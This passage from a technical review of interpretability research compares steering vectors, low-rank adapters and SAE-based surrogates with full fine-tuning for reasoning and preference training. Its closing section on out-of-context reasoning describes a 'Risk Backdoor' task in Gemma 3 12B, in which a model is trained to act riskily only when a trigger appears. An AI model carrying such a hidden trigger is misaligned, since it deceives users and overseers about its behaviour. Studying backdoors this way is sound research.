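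In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", but the vector was less closely aligned with it (cosine 0.12, versus 0.37 for "To" in Qwen) and closed only a modest part of the gap. When the model always picked its most probable token, adding "Step" by hand worked better than the vector. This may be because the vector stays on after the first token and disturbs the rest of the answer.

The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer scored 36.9% and has one more layer to pass through. Sinii and colleagues traced its route by adding it at different points in that layer:

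- When they added it after the whole layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector.
- When they added it after the attention block, so that only the feed-forward block could process it, it kept more than half of its gain.
- When they also let it reach the "values" of one particular attention head, it recovered the rest.

An attention head copies information between tokens by taking a weighted average of their values. The weights add up to one, so a constant added to every value comes out unchanged, whichever tokens the head attends to. The head therefore adds another constant before the feed-forward block. A vector trained directly for that position reached 38.8%. It promoted "To", as the last-layer vector did, but it also favoured line breaks, the markers that begin Python comments, and "calculations" over "solution". In Llama, no single head accounted for the part of the gain that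 depended on attention.

Vectors trained at different layers could achieve similar scores in different ways. In Qwen, the vectors at the first 27 layers had similar average effects at the end of the network, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between any two. Their cosine similarity with the last-layer vector's effect was only about 0.21. Someone who trained only the last-layer vector might have concluded that reasoning training mostly changes how an answer begins, but a vector a few layers earlier would have suggested a different explanation.

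Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between related models. On a scale where 1 is the gain from the recipient's own vectors, ten of the fourteen transfers scored below 0.4. Vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 0.94 of the gain, but transfer in the other direction gave only 0.38. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, with a score of −0.34. They conclude that further tuning largely preserves the useful directions, which is more than these figures support. A similar experiment could have tested whether the fully tuned reasoning models use the vectors' directions, but the main experiments only compare against those models' scores.

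### A rank-1 adapter with 448 parts

Ward and colleagues used distillation instead of reinforcement learning. They trained a rank-1 LoRA in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and compared it with a full fine-tune. The models' accuracies correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Test | Base | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
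|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 7 | 15 | 18 | 73% |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 417 | 455 | 461 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 97 | 115 | 117 | 90% |

One problem on AIME changes recovery by 9 percentage points, so the range from 73% to 90% may be mostly noise.

The adapter changes seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which gives 448 readable numbers per token. Some have an obvious pattern. For example, one is large at the word "Wait", and another at numerals that give positions in molecule names. A language model rated 22% of the 448 as having a single clear meaning, roughly the same proportion as for ordinary neurons. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 together. It produced about 2,000 features, and the language model rated 62% of them clear. Many concerned mathematical symbols, formatting and numbers, and others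 marked steps in the reasoning.

Causal tests were less successful. Removing all the adapter's changes to attention lowered its scores but left them above the base model's. Removing its changes to the feed-forward blocks lowered the scores much more, to below the base model's on one of the three tests. These results show that the adapter depends on those parts, but not that the labels describe what they do. When Ward and colleagues added individual directions to the model's activations, they saw little effect until the additions were more than 50 times their normal size. At that strength, the model tended to write "Wait" and change course.

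They call this result inconclusive. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that adding random noise to a reasoning model's activations also makes it write "Wait" more often. A large change to the activations in almost any direction might therefore produce the same behaviour. The rank-1 study used the fully fine-tuned model only for its scores, so it didn't test whether that model has any of the 448 directions.

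### Even smaller updates

Much smaller surrogates can still nearly match full fine-tuning under reinforcement learning, but not under supervised training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76% on GSM8K. By training only 13 parameters, Morris and colleagues raised this to 91% with reinforcement learning but only to 83% with supervised training. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

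They attribute the difference to how much information the training signal contains. If a model makes k attempts at a problem and each is marked only right or wrong, the rewards contain at most k bits. A written solution contains far more, including choices of wording that don't affect the answer, and the supervised loss trains the model to reproduce all of it. This plausibly explains why a tiny update is enough to earn the reward. But it doesn't limit what full fine-tuning learns, because many different updates can do equally well on a reward with so little information.

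How many numbers must be trained also depends on the base model. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, training 196 numbers recovered 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 29% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also took their full fine-tuning scores from another group's work, so part of any gap between small and full fine-tuning may come from differences between the two set-ups.

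A surrogate can fall short even when its restricted form allows a good solution, because training may not find it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained one tiny adapter directly on the reward and another of the same kind to copy a model that reinforcement learning had already tuned through a rank-64 LoRA. On mathematics, the copy earned about 10% more reward after the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to feedback on every token when copying the tuned model, whereas the reward gives one score for a whole answer. In Meral and colleagues' work on image generators, however, vectors trained on the reward scored higher than those trained to imitate a tuned model.

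The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how closely a surrogate will follow full fine-tuning. The kernel theory predicts that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as its rank rises, but *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that, under one common recipe for reinforcement learning, LoRA was stable at low ranks and then failed abruptly as the rank increased. Two other kinds of adapter stayed stable over a wider range of settings and were competitive with full fine-tuning, while changing less than 0.6% of the model's parameters.

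### Copying a reasoning model

The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues are imitation surrogates. They trained adapters for two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its distilled reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. One layer of the surrogate computes

h′ = h + attention_tuned(h)

h″ = h′ + feedforward_base(h′) + T(h′)

T(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

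The adapter T has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts how fine-tuning changed the feed-forward block's output instead of rebuilding its own input. Each of its features therefore stands for part of the change. Training adjusts only the adapters, which for the smaller pair of models have 8,192 features per layer, about 229,000 in total. The loss penalizes mismatched output probabilities and residual streams, and it also includes a sparsity penalty on active features and a bridging loss. The bridging loss compares the tuned model's output probabilities with those produced by running the early layers of one model followed by the later layers of the other. Without it, the residual streams still matched closely, but the outputs diverged more when Hu and colleagues replaced only some of the tuned model's layers.

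To judge the adapters fairly, they also trained an unrestricted copy, which they call the skyline. They started with the hybrid model, which combines the base model's feed-forward blocks with the rest of the tuned model, and trained all of its feed-forward weights to copy the tuned model. The figures below are for the smaller pair and give the share of tokens on which each model's top choice differed from the tuned model's.

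| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter | 9.2% |
| Skyline | 8.5% |

The densest adapter closed 19.3 of the 20 points that changes to the feed-forward blocks could close. Agreement on individual tokens is easy to achieve, since the base model already matched the tuned model on 61% of them (first row). The fall from 39.2% to 28.5% comes from changes in attention and other parts, which the surrogate copies from the tuned model without explaining them.

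A language model classed only about 9% of the features as behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking a step. It classed about 48% as general language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% as technical content. Removing the reasoning features shortened the average response from 7,216 tokens to 2,794 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing the general language features, of which there were five times as many, shortened responses by half as much and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Hu and colleagues stress that, relative to the other groups, the reasoning features affect length more than accuracy. But removing them lowered accuracy at least as much as removing either of the other groups, so they affect more than style.

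Hesitation depends on 5,623 features, or 2.5% of the total. Of these, 4,812 promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 respond to fixed formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing both groups reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. Adding both to the hybrid, without the rest of the adapter, brought it back to 5.5 and restored about three quarters of the response length. Adding either group alone had little effect. In one example, the tuned model had reached the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The features that promoted "Wait" received no meaningful input from the answer or from any adapter feature that checked it. The fine-tuned part of the mechanism seems to be closer to a reflex than a response to a suspected error, although the base model's blocks might do some checking.

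Hu and colleagues confirmed the finding by suppressing these features in the tuned model. They subtracted the features at half strength because full strength made the output incoherent. Among the language-model studies in this section that trained a surrogate, only this one intervened on the tuned model to test a cause found in the surrogate.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also used imitation, training one steering vector at each chosen layer to copy models tuned by reinforcement learning. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning. They did much worse at copying teachers that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. Vectors near the output were also weak unless their strength could vary from token to token, because few layers remain there to turn a constant vector into different effects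 for different inputs.

Cai and colleagues then trained a series of vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier ones at every layer. On a set of science questions, the first reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. In their setting, then, a good score is weak evidence that full fine-tuning uses one particular direction. Sinii and colleagues also used the reward to train vectors at right angles to their originals, at two layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither new vector matched the original.

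### Where the surrogates agree

Both kinds of surrogate suggest that changes to feed-forward processing matter more than changes to attention. Most of the rank-1 adapter's effect depended on its feed-forward parts, and Qwen's second-to-last vector worked mainly through the feed-forward block. Hu and colleagues' hybrid showed little sign of reasoning even though it had all the tuned model's attention weights. The rank-1 adapter and the transcoder adapters also have components for "Wait" and many more for mathematical content.

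The vectors of Sinii and colleagues and the transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues gave different accounts of reasoning training, but the difference could come from the training data rather than the surrogates. Both studies include work on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vectors promoted "To" at the start of an answer, while the adapters contained thousands of features for hesitation. Sinii and colleagues trained on rewards for the model's own answers, whereas the tuned model that Hu and colleagues studied had learned from 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 and may hesitate because DeepSeek-R1 does. The rank-1 adapter matches the transcoder study more closely in its objective, but it used only 1,000 solutions and a different base model.

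| Study | Kind of surrogate | Training signal | Evidence from inside the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinii and colleagues, vectors at all layers | Same-objective | Reward for correct answers | None, scores only |
| Sinii and colleagues, single vectors | Same-objective | Reward for correct answers | None in the main experiments, scores only |
| Ward and colleagues, rank-1 adapter | Same-objective | 1,000 written solutions | None, scores only |
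| Morris and colleagues | Same-objective | Reward for correct answers | None, scores from another group |
| Hu and colleagues | Imitation | Tuned model's outputs and activations | Suppressed hesitation features |
| Cai and colleagues | Imitation | Tuned model's outputs | Measured changes in activations |

The measurements in the last row are fairly coarse. Cai and colleagues looked at the 10% of directions along which the base model's activations vary most. Their vectors had only 1 to 2% of their energy there, where random vectors would have 10%. During stable reinforcement learning, the tuned model's activation changes also stayed mostly outside these directions. But the vectors and the activation changes could still differ widely within the other 90% of directions. They also found that vectors trained to copy a fully tuned teacher pointed in broadly similar directions to vectors trained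 to copy a LoRA teacher. This is some evidence that the two forms of training have similar effects, although copying both teachers through constant vectors could hide differences between them.

### Does training only bring out latent skill?

Sinii and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning only amplifies latent skills, but this depends on their doubtful assumption that a steering vector can't add anything new. Meral and colleagues fitted steering vectors to image models that had learned to draw six fictional people, whom the base model couldn't draw. The vectors still recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness. One could reply that the vectors only selected a combination of features the base model already knew, such as noses and hairstyles. But then almost anything a model could learn would count as latent, and the claim about reasoning would be nearly trivial.

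There is better evidence for latent skill that doesn't involve a surrogate. A base model that gains 10 points from the word "To" must already have been able to solve those problems. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model through reinforcement learning at 13 checkpoints. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Before training, it could already solve 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, though some of those successes may have been lucky guesses. That share rose to 96.9% after training, so the model didn't lose solutions overall as it became more accurate.

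Bangera and Gupta also planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint and for all three types of mistake, with no clear trend. This suggests that training didn't improve the model's internal representation of errors. But first-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so a change in representation would have had little improvement to explain. A longer or more successful run would be a harder test.

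The weight changes may be simpler than their number suggests. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that updates during this kind of training largely follow a single direction, and that models rebuilt from that direction alone keep most of their performance on MATH. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise describes extensive earlier evidence that most of the improvement in reasoning lies in the rank-1 part of the weight updates. Because this evidence comes from the tuned models' own weights, it supports low-rank surrogates more directly than matching scores do. But the rank-1 part of a trained update may differ from what training a rank-1 adapter would produce. A simple update also might not amplify an existing skill, since a small change could connect existing parts in a new way.

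Ward and colleagues' study of backtracking provides evidence of such a connection. They used a distilled reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, which often abandons one approach and tries another. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and averaged its activations from shortly before these switches, usually around the start of the previous sentence. They then subtracted the base model's overall average activation to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack far more often, and worked about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

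So the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the tuned model used it to backtrack. "Amplification" describes this result poorly, because strengthening the signal in the base model wasn't enough to produce the behaviour. The experiment covers one distilled model and one behaviour, and the direction was often active when no backtracking followed. According to Meral and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues closed most of the gap to reasoning models by adding steering vectors only at points selected by a classifier. That would fit a middle position, in which the base model has many of the separate skills and training teaches it when to use them. A constant vector can't encode this timing directly. Its effect can depend on context only through later layers, so a surrogate of this form may miss the part of reasoning training that is new.

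## What does a surrogate built from labelled features say about preference training?

Ferrao and colleagues built a feature-steering adapter that can change different labelled features at each token, unlike a constant vector. They trained it on preference data in Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, two instruction-tuned models from Google, and concluded that preference training favours the style of an answer over concepts such as honesty.

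### How the adapter works

The model and its SAE stay frozen, and only the adapter learns. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and have 65,536 features for the 2B model and 16,384 for the 9B model. At layer 12, the SAE converts the activation h into feature values f, and the adapter uses h to compute a change v for every feature:

z = W_a h + b_a

v = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0)

Each feature has its own trainable threshold τ. If τ is 0.2, a z of 0.5 raises the feature by 0.3, a z of −0.5 lowers it by 0.3, and a z of 0.1 leaves it alone. This function is known as a soft threshold. The new activation is

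h′ = h + W_dec [ReLU(f + v) − f]

Because of the ReLU, the adapter can raise an inactive feature but can't lower it. The part of h that the SAE doesn't reconstruct passes through unchanged.

The training data was UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer to each, in a version scored by an automatic reward model. The loss was SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) plus a sparsity penalty:

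L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ ) + α‖v‖₁

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and |y| an answer's length in tokens. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable per token than the rejected one, and γ sets the target margin. With the settings used (β = 10, γ = 5), a model that assigned both answers the same probability per token would have a preference loss of 5.01. The last term penalises the total size of the changes, which pushes most of them to zero. The trained adapters changed an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

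### The style finding

A language model, DeepSeek V3, sorted the features by their written labels. "Style" features concerned punctuation, lists, headings and other presentation, while "alignment" features concerned ethics, safety, honesty and the like. The adapter increased the share of active features that were about style by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model. The share about alignment fell by 44% and 54%, respectively.

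A feature can be active often without affecting the loss. Ferrao and colleagues therefore zeroed the adapter's changes to one category of features at a time and measured the preference loss again.

| Adapter's changes switched off | 2B loss | 9B loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (the base model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

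In the 2B model, switching off the style features undid 58% of the adapter's improvement, and switching off the alignment features undid 1%. Per feature, the effect of style was 37 times as large as that of alignment.

The 9B result is much less clear. Style accounted for 21% of the improvement and alignment for 6%. Per feature, style contributed about 5.5 times as much as alignment, a ratio that the paper's text rounds to nearly 6 and its appendix gives as 4.83. With both categories turned off, the adapter kept 55% of its improvement, so more than half of what it learned was in features that the classifier put in neither category.

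The contribution of the alignment features also depends on which other features are switched off. Switching off the alignment features alone raised the 9B model's loss by 0.21, but switching them off after the style features raised it by another 0.89. The two groups partly substitute for each other, so removing one at a time understates how much each contributes.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that couldn't use the style features. The 2B adapter's loss fell only to 3.90, but the 9B adapter's fell to 2.62, which is 96% of the original improvement, even though the original 9B adapter had used style features. Both new adapters scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 4.0 points at 2B and 0.7 at 9B.

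### How reliable are the labels?

The style finding depends on the labels, which are short explanations written by a language model, and on DeepSeek's sorting of them. To check the sorting, one of the researchers classified 300 labels per category for each model without seeing DeepSeek's answers.

Agreement on style was good in the 2B model, where DeepSeek found 69 of the 94 style features the researcher identified, but in the 9B model it found only 23 of 67. If that sample is representative, the 9B adapter that was meant to work without style features still had access to more than 2,000 of them. Its loss of 2.62 is therefore weak evidence that style features are unnecessary. DeepSeek made the opposite error with alignment, where the researcher judged that about half of the features it included didn't belong.

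Ferrao and colleagues answer part of this objection with a worst-case calculation. They assume that every feature wrongly included in a category had no effect on the loss, and recalculate the ratio of style to alignment per feature. It falls to 21.7 for the 2B model and 3.1 for the 9B model, so style still has the larger effect per feature. The calculation doesn't cover features that DeepSeek missed.

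Nobody checked the explanations themselves against the text on which the features are active, and they came without quality scores. Some look doubtful. When the 2B adapter answered questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s, the feature it raised most in each case was one labelled as legal terminology. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from Gemma-2-9B, using a Gemma Scope SAE trained further on conversations. The explanation for feature 10776 was "hedging or clarification language" before that training and questions about illegal or harmful activities afterwards. A researcher would count the feature as style under the first explanation and as alignment under the second. The extra training may have changed what the feature responds to, or the explanations may be unreliable.

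Labels can also emphasise the surface form of text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by two methods, one based on an SAE and the other on a language model that reads the answers. Both detected that the newer version used more tables. The language model described this as presenting "organized and structured information", while the SAE method described it as the use of pipe and hyphen characters. If Gemma's features are labelled in the same way, some of what Ferrao and colleagues count as punctuation may help to organise an answer's content.

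### Is the adapter a proxy for full preference training?

Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a diagnostic tool, not as a competitor to full fine-tuning. For that purpose, it should at least behave like the fully tuned model. They fully fine-tuned the 2B model, and for the 9B model they used a checkpoint released by SimPO's developers. Besides TruthfulQA, they used MMLU to test general knowledge and GSM8K to test school mathematics.

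| Model | Preference loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 6.99 | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 |
| 2B full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 |
| 2B adapter | 2.58 | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 |
| 9B base | 6.09 | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 |
| 9B full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 58.24 | 59.40 | 77.78 |
| 9B adapter | 2.46 | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 |

The adapters recovered 92% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss at 2B and 108% at 9B. But the 9B model with the adapter solved none of the mathematics problems, while the fully tuned model solved 78%. At 2B, both kinds of training ruined the model's ability to do mathematics, so the adapter reproduced that harm as well as the improvement in loss.

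The adapters also damaged the models' ordinary writing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20% with the adapter. The 2B model's fell from 8.48% to 0.98%, and sample answers ran words together. With adapters trained without style features, the win rates were still only 5.57% and 2.93%. The comparison didn't include the fully tuned models, but Ferrao and colleagues note that SimPO produces coherent models when it trains all the weights.

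A model can reach a low preference loss and still write unreadable text, because the loss only compares the probabilities the model gives to two supplied answers. Both probabilities can fall, as long as that of the rejected answer falls further. SimPO also has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, and Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this makes training unstable. Ferrao and colleagues suspect the same cause and found that a lower learning rate didn't help much. But the fully tuned 9B model was also trained without such a term and kept its mathematical ability, so the missing term can't be the whole explanation. The restriction to one layer and one dictionary must have contributed, unless differences between the two training set-ups did.

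Adapters with almost the same preference loss can score very differently on GSM8K. An earlier version of the 2B adapter, which used a different SAE for the same layer and allowed feature values to go below zero, had a loss of 2.60 and scored 44.05%, compared with 2.58 and 7.05% for the final version.

Ferrao and colleagues did not test the style finding inside a fully tuned model. They measured feature activity and switched features off only in their adapters, and used the fully tuned models only for scores. They support a wider conclusion partly with theory, by showing that the adapter's changes amount to a restricted kind of LoRA update. They also argue that an adapter limited to labelled features transparently reflects the pressures in the objective, which is a more modest claim than one about what full fine-tuning learns. They acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the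 SAEs, and that they studied small models, intervened at one layer and relied on an imperfect classifier. They leave a comparison with model diffing to future work.

### Can a dictionary from before tuning show what tuning adds?

The SAE learned its features before preference training began, so it has no label for any new concept that full fine-tuning creates. Ferrao and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that a fixed feature dictionary also has an advantage. When researchers apply an old SAE to a tuned model, they can't be sure that its features still fit. The adapter avoids this problem because the layers below it are frozen, so the SAE always receives activations from the base model.

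Even if the objection is right, the adapter can still produce a new kind of change. The 9B dictionary has 16,384 directions in a stream of 3,584 dimensions, and a mixture of them can point almost anywhere. The danger is that when the adapter combines old features into something new, the labels describe only the individual features and not their combined effect. This could explain why legal terminology was so prominent in answers about Broadway.

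A dictionary can be incomplete even without any tuning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an official SAE left 26.7% of the variation in Gemma 2 2B's activations unexplained, although an SAE of the newer Gemma 3 1B left only 1.1% unexplained.

Tuning seems to make SAEs fit worse. K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained LoRA adapters of four ranks in Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instructions. K subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's and passed the differences through Gemma Scope SAEs at six layers. The size of the error divided by the size of the difference ranged from 1.13 to 2.46, where a value above 1 is worse than predicting no change. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

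This test puts the old dictionary at a disadvantage, because the Gemma Scope SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. If tuning simply halves an existing feature, the difference points opposite to that feature's direction. An SAE whose feature values can't be negative has no direct way to represent that difference, even though its dictionary contains the right feature. K also compared the directions in the new and old dictionaries. The average best match for a new direction had a cosine of 0.07, which he describes as slightly above chance, but the best of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would reach about the same value. The new directions were therefore as unrelated to the old ones as random directions are, either because tuning had added new structure or because many features in the new SAEs had hardly moved from their random starting values.

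Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B and applied old SAEs to whole activations instead. After training on each of four tasks, the activations had a cosine of at least 0.96 with those from before training. A cosine of 0.96 still allows a sideways change 29% as long as the original activation, which isn't negligible, but the SAE's feature values changed much more. At layer 22, their cosine with the values from before training was 0.557 for a logical inference task and 0.707 for refusing harmful requests. The old SAEs clearly register the effects of full fine-tuning, but this experiment didn't test how well they reconstruct the tuned model's activations or whether their feature labels still apply.

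A better fit doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on a fine-tuned model had much lower reconstruction error than those trained on the base model but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. Wedgwood and colleagues, however, found that further training their SAE improved steering in the 9B model, though it made no difference on average in the 2B model. The further-trained SAE also concentrated the preference signal. The features most likely to be suppressed numbered 186 with the original 9B SAE and 83 with the new one, and only 49 were in both sets. The features a surrogate identifies therefore depend partly on the dictionary it uses.

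Preference training may add few new features. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) examined the same 9B SimPO checkpoint used above as the fully tuned model. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on two models at once, which learns a shared list of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, the feature counts as unique to the other. They found no features unique to either the SimPO model or the instruction-tuned model it started from. Earlier crosscoders tended to find too many unique features. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), most features that one such method found only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B showed signs of being artefacts. The SimPO result comes from a single layer, but it is the best available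 support for using an old dictionary in this case. Full fine-tuning could still have changed how existing features combine or when they activate in ways that the adapter doesn't.

Newer methods are designed to find what tuning changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports tests on ten models that researchers had trained to have particular behaviours. In all ten, the method found at least one feature that passed causal checks, such as adding the feature to the model or removing it. These were narrow fine-tunes, and preference training on varied conversations may be harder to describe with a few features.

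### Does full preference training favour style?

The fullest independent evidence about the SimPO checkpoint neither confirms nor refutes the style finding. Because the direct comparison found no unique features, Boughorbel and colleagues compared the SimPO model and the instruction-tuned model separately with the original pretrained model, and had a language model sort the distinctive features of each. They report that under SimPO the share of features concerned with safety rose by 32.8% (from 18 features to 19), the share concerned with following instructions rose by 151.7% (from 2 features to 4), and the share concerned with structured output fell by 37.1% (from 8 features to 4). These changes look like the reverse of the adapter's behaviour, but the counts are very small, and the researchers didn't test whether any of these features affected the model's answers.

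Human preferences suggest that SimPO improved more than style. On LMArena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, the SimPO model scored 1260 and the instruction-tuned model 1241 after a statistical correction for style, a 19-point lead that corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The lead was larger for creative writing (28 points) than for mathematics or coding (11 each). Without the uncorrected scores, one can't tell how much style contributed to the lead before the correction.

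A second surrogate built from the same preference dataset suggests that different aspects of style matter. Wedgwood and colleagues counted how often each SAE feature was active in preferred and rejected answers, given the features of the prompt, rather than training an adapter on a loss. They then suppressed the features associated with rejected answers while the model wrote. This raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, from 4.39 to 5.02. Fine-tuning with DPO, a widely used preference method, reached 5.05. The writing didn't collapse, which makes this surrogate a more credible guide to useful preference training than the adapter.

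They then sorted the 50 features most strongly associated with rejected answers and the 50 most strongly associated with preferred ones. Features that helped to manage the conversation, for example by hedging or asking for clarification, made up 34 of the rejected group and 28 of the preferred group, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only 1 feature in the rejected group and 5 in the preferred group concerned structure, compared with 6 of the random features. Wedgwood and colleagues point out the contrast with the formatting features that the adapter relied on. In both studies presentation mattered more than subject matter, but in one that meant formatting and in the other it meant conversational manner. The studies used different layers, SAEs and starting models, so the difference in their results may not be due to preference training.

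Features about content can also carry preferences. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a small reward model built on SAE features, and four of the ten features most relevant to preferences on TruthfulQA concerned whether a statement was correct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists ethics and factual accuracy among the features associated with human preferences. Both papers study models that judge answers, not models trained to write them, but they show that SAEs can pick up such content when preferences in the data depend on it. The adapter's emphasis on style may therefore reflect UltraFeedback and its automatic scorer as much as preference training in general.

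Developers' updates can change formatting a great deal. Between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite compared in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The paper compares finished models rather than the separate stages of their training, so it can't show whether preference training caused these changes.

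The surrogates give little evidence that preference training favours longer answers. With the adapter, answers became shorter on average in the 2B model and longer in the 9B model. Wedgwood and colleagues found that their method made Gemma's answers on AlpacaEval slightly shorter. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length to reduce the effect of length, so a surrogate trained on that loss can't show whether a different loss would reward longer answers.

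## Can the restriction itself change how broadly a model generalises?

Most tests of the reasoning and preference surrogates used inputs much like the training data, but a restriction may matter more on other inputs. In the worked example, training a steering vector on one input had the same effect on every other input, whereas full fine-tuning mainly affected similar inputs. A restricted update might therefore generalise more broadly from narrow training data than full fine-tuning would. A researcher who studied only the surrogate would then overestimate how broadly the fully tuned model generalises.

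### Out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning is the use of information from fine-tuning data to answer questions of a quite different kind, when the prompt doesn't contain that information. Suppose a model trains on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. No single example identifies the city, but the model may afterwards be able to name it and answer factual questions about it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examines this task, called Locations, and three others in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

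- In Functions, the model learns to predict the outputs of a function with a random codename, for example one that computes 3x + 2. The test asks it to describe the function.
- In Risky/Safe Behaviour, the model learns always to choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer, without labels saying which is which. The test asks about its attitude to risk.
- In Risk Backdoor, the model learns to choose the risky option only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The test asks whether it has a backdoor of this kind.

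The researchers trained rank-64 LoRA adapters in the feed-forward blocks, either at every layer or at just one. The single-layer adapters added nearly the same direction at every token, although a rank-64 adapter can add a different mixture of directions at each. When they extracted this direction and added it to the base model as a constant vector, the model could also describe the function, though less reliably than with the adapter.

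They also trained steering vectors directly on the tasks. On every task except Risk Backdoor, these did as well as the adapters or better. The researchers helped the vectors somewhat by choosing where to add them, which a vector can't learn for itself. They added them at the codename in Functions and Locations, and at the last token before the answer in the risk tasks.

The paper's explanation is that the base model already represents concepts such as caution, and that its later layers use these representations for many purposes. Moving activations towards the concept improves performance on the training task and related tasks together. For the model trained to choose safely, the words closest to the extracted direction included "cautious" and "lowering", along with similar words in other languages. The directions for the other tasks had no readable words close to them.

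Restricting the adapters to one layer made a large difference to out-of-context reasoning. Models with adapters at every layer showed almost none on Functions or Locations. A single-layer adapter did well on Functions at many early and middle layers, and had some success on Locations. The paper suggests that training only one layer avoids overfitting. If full fine-tuning behaves like the all-layer adapters, a single-layer surrogate would wrongly suggest that full fine-tuning produces this kind of reasoning. But the paper compares vectors only with LoRA, so it doesn't show how full fine-tuning behaves.

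A vector's success also doesn't show which direction another update uses. Vectors trained for the same function with five different seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. They were also unlike the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations on the function's real name and on its codename. Cai and colleagues' series of perpendicular vectors supports the same conclusion.

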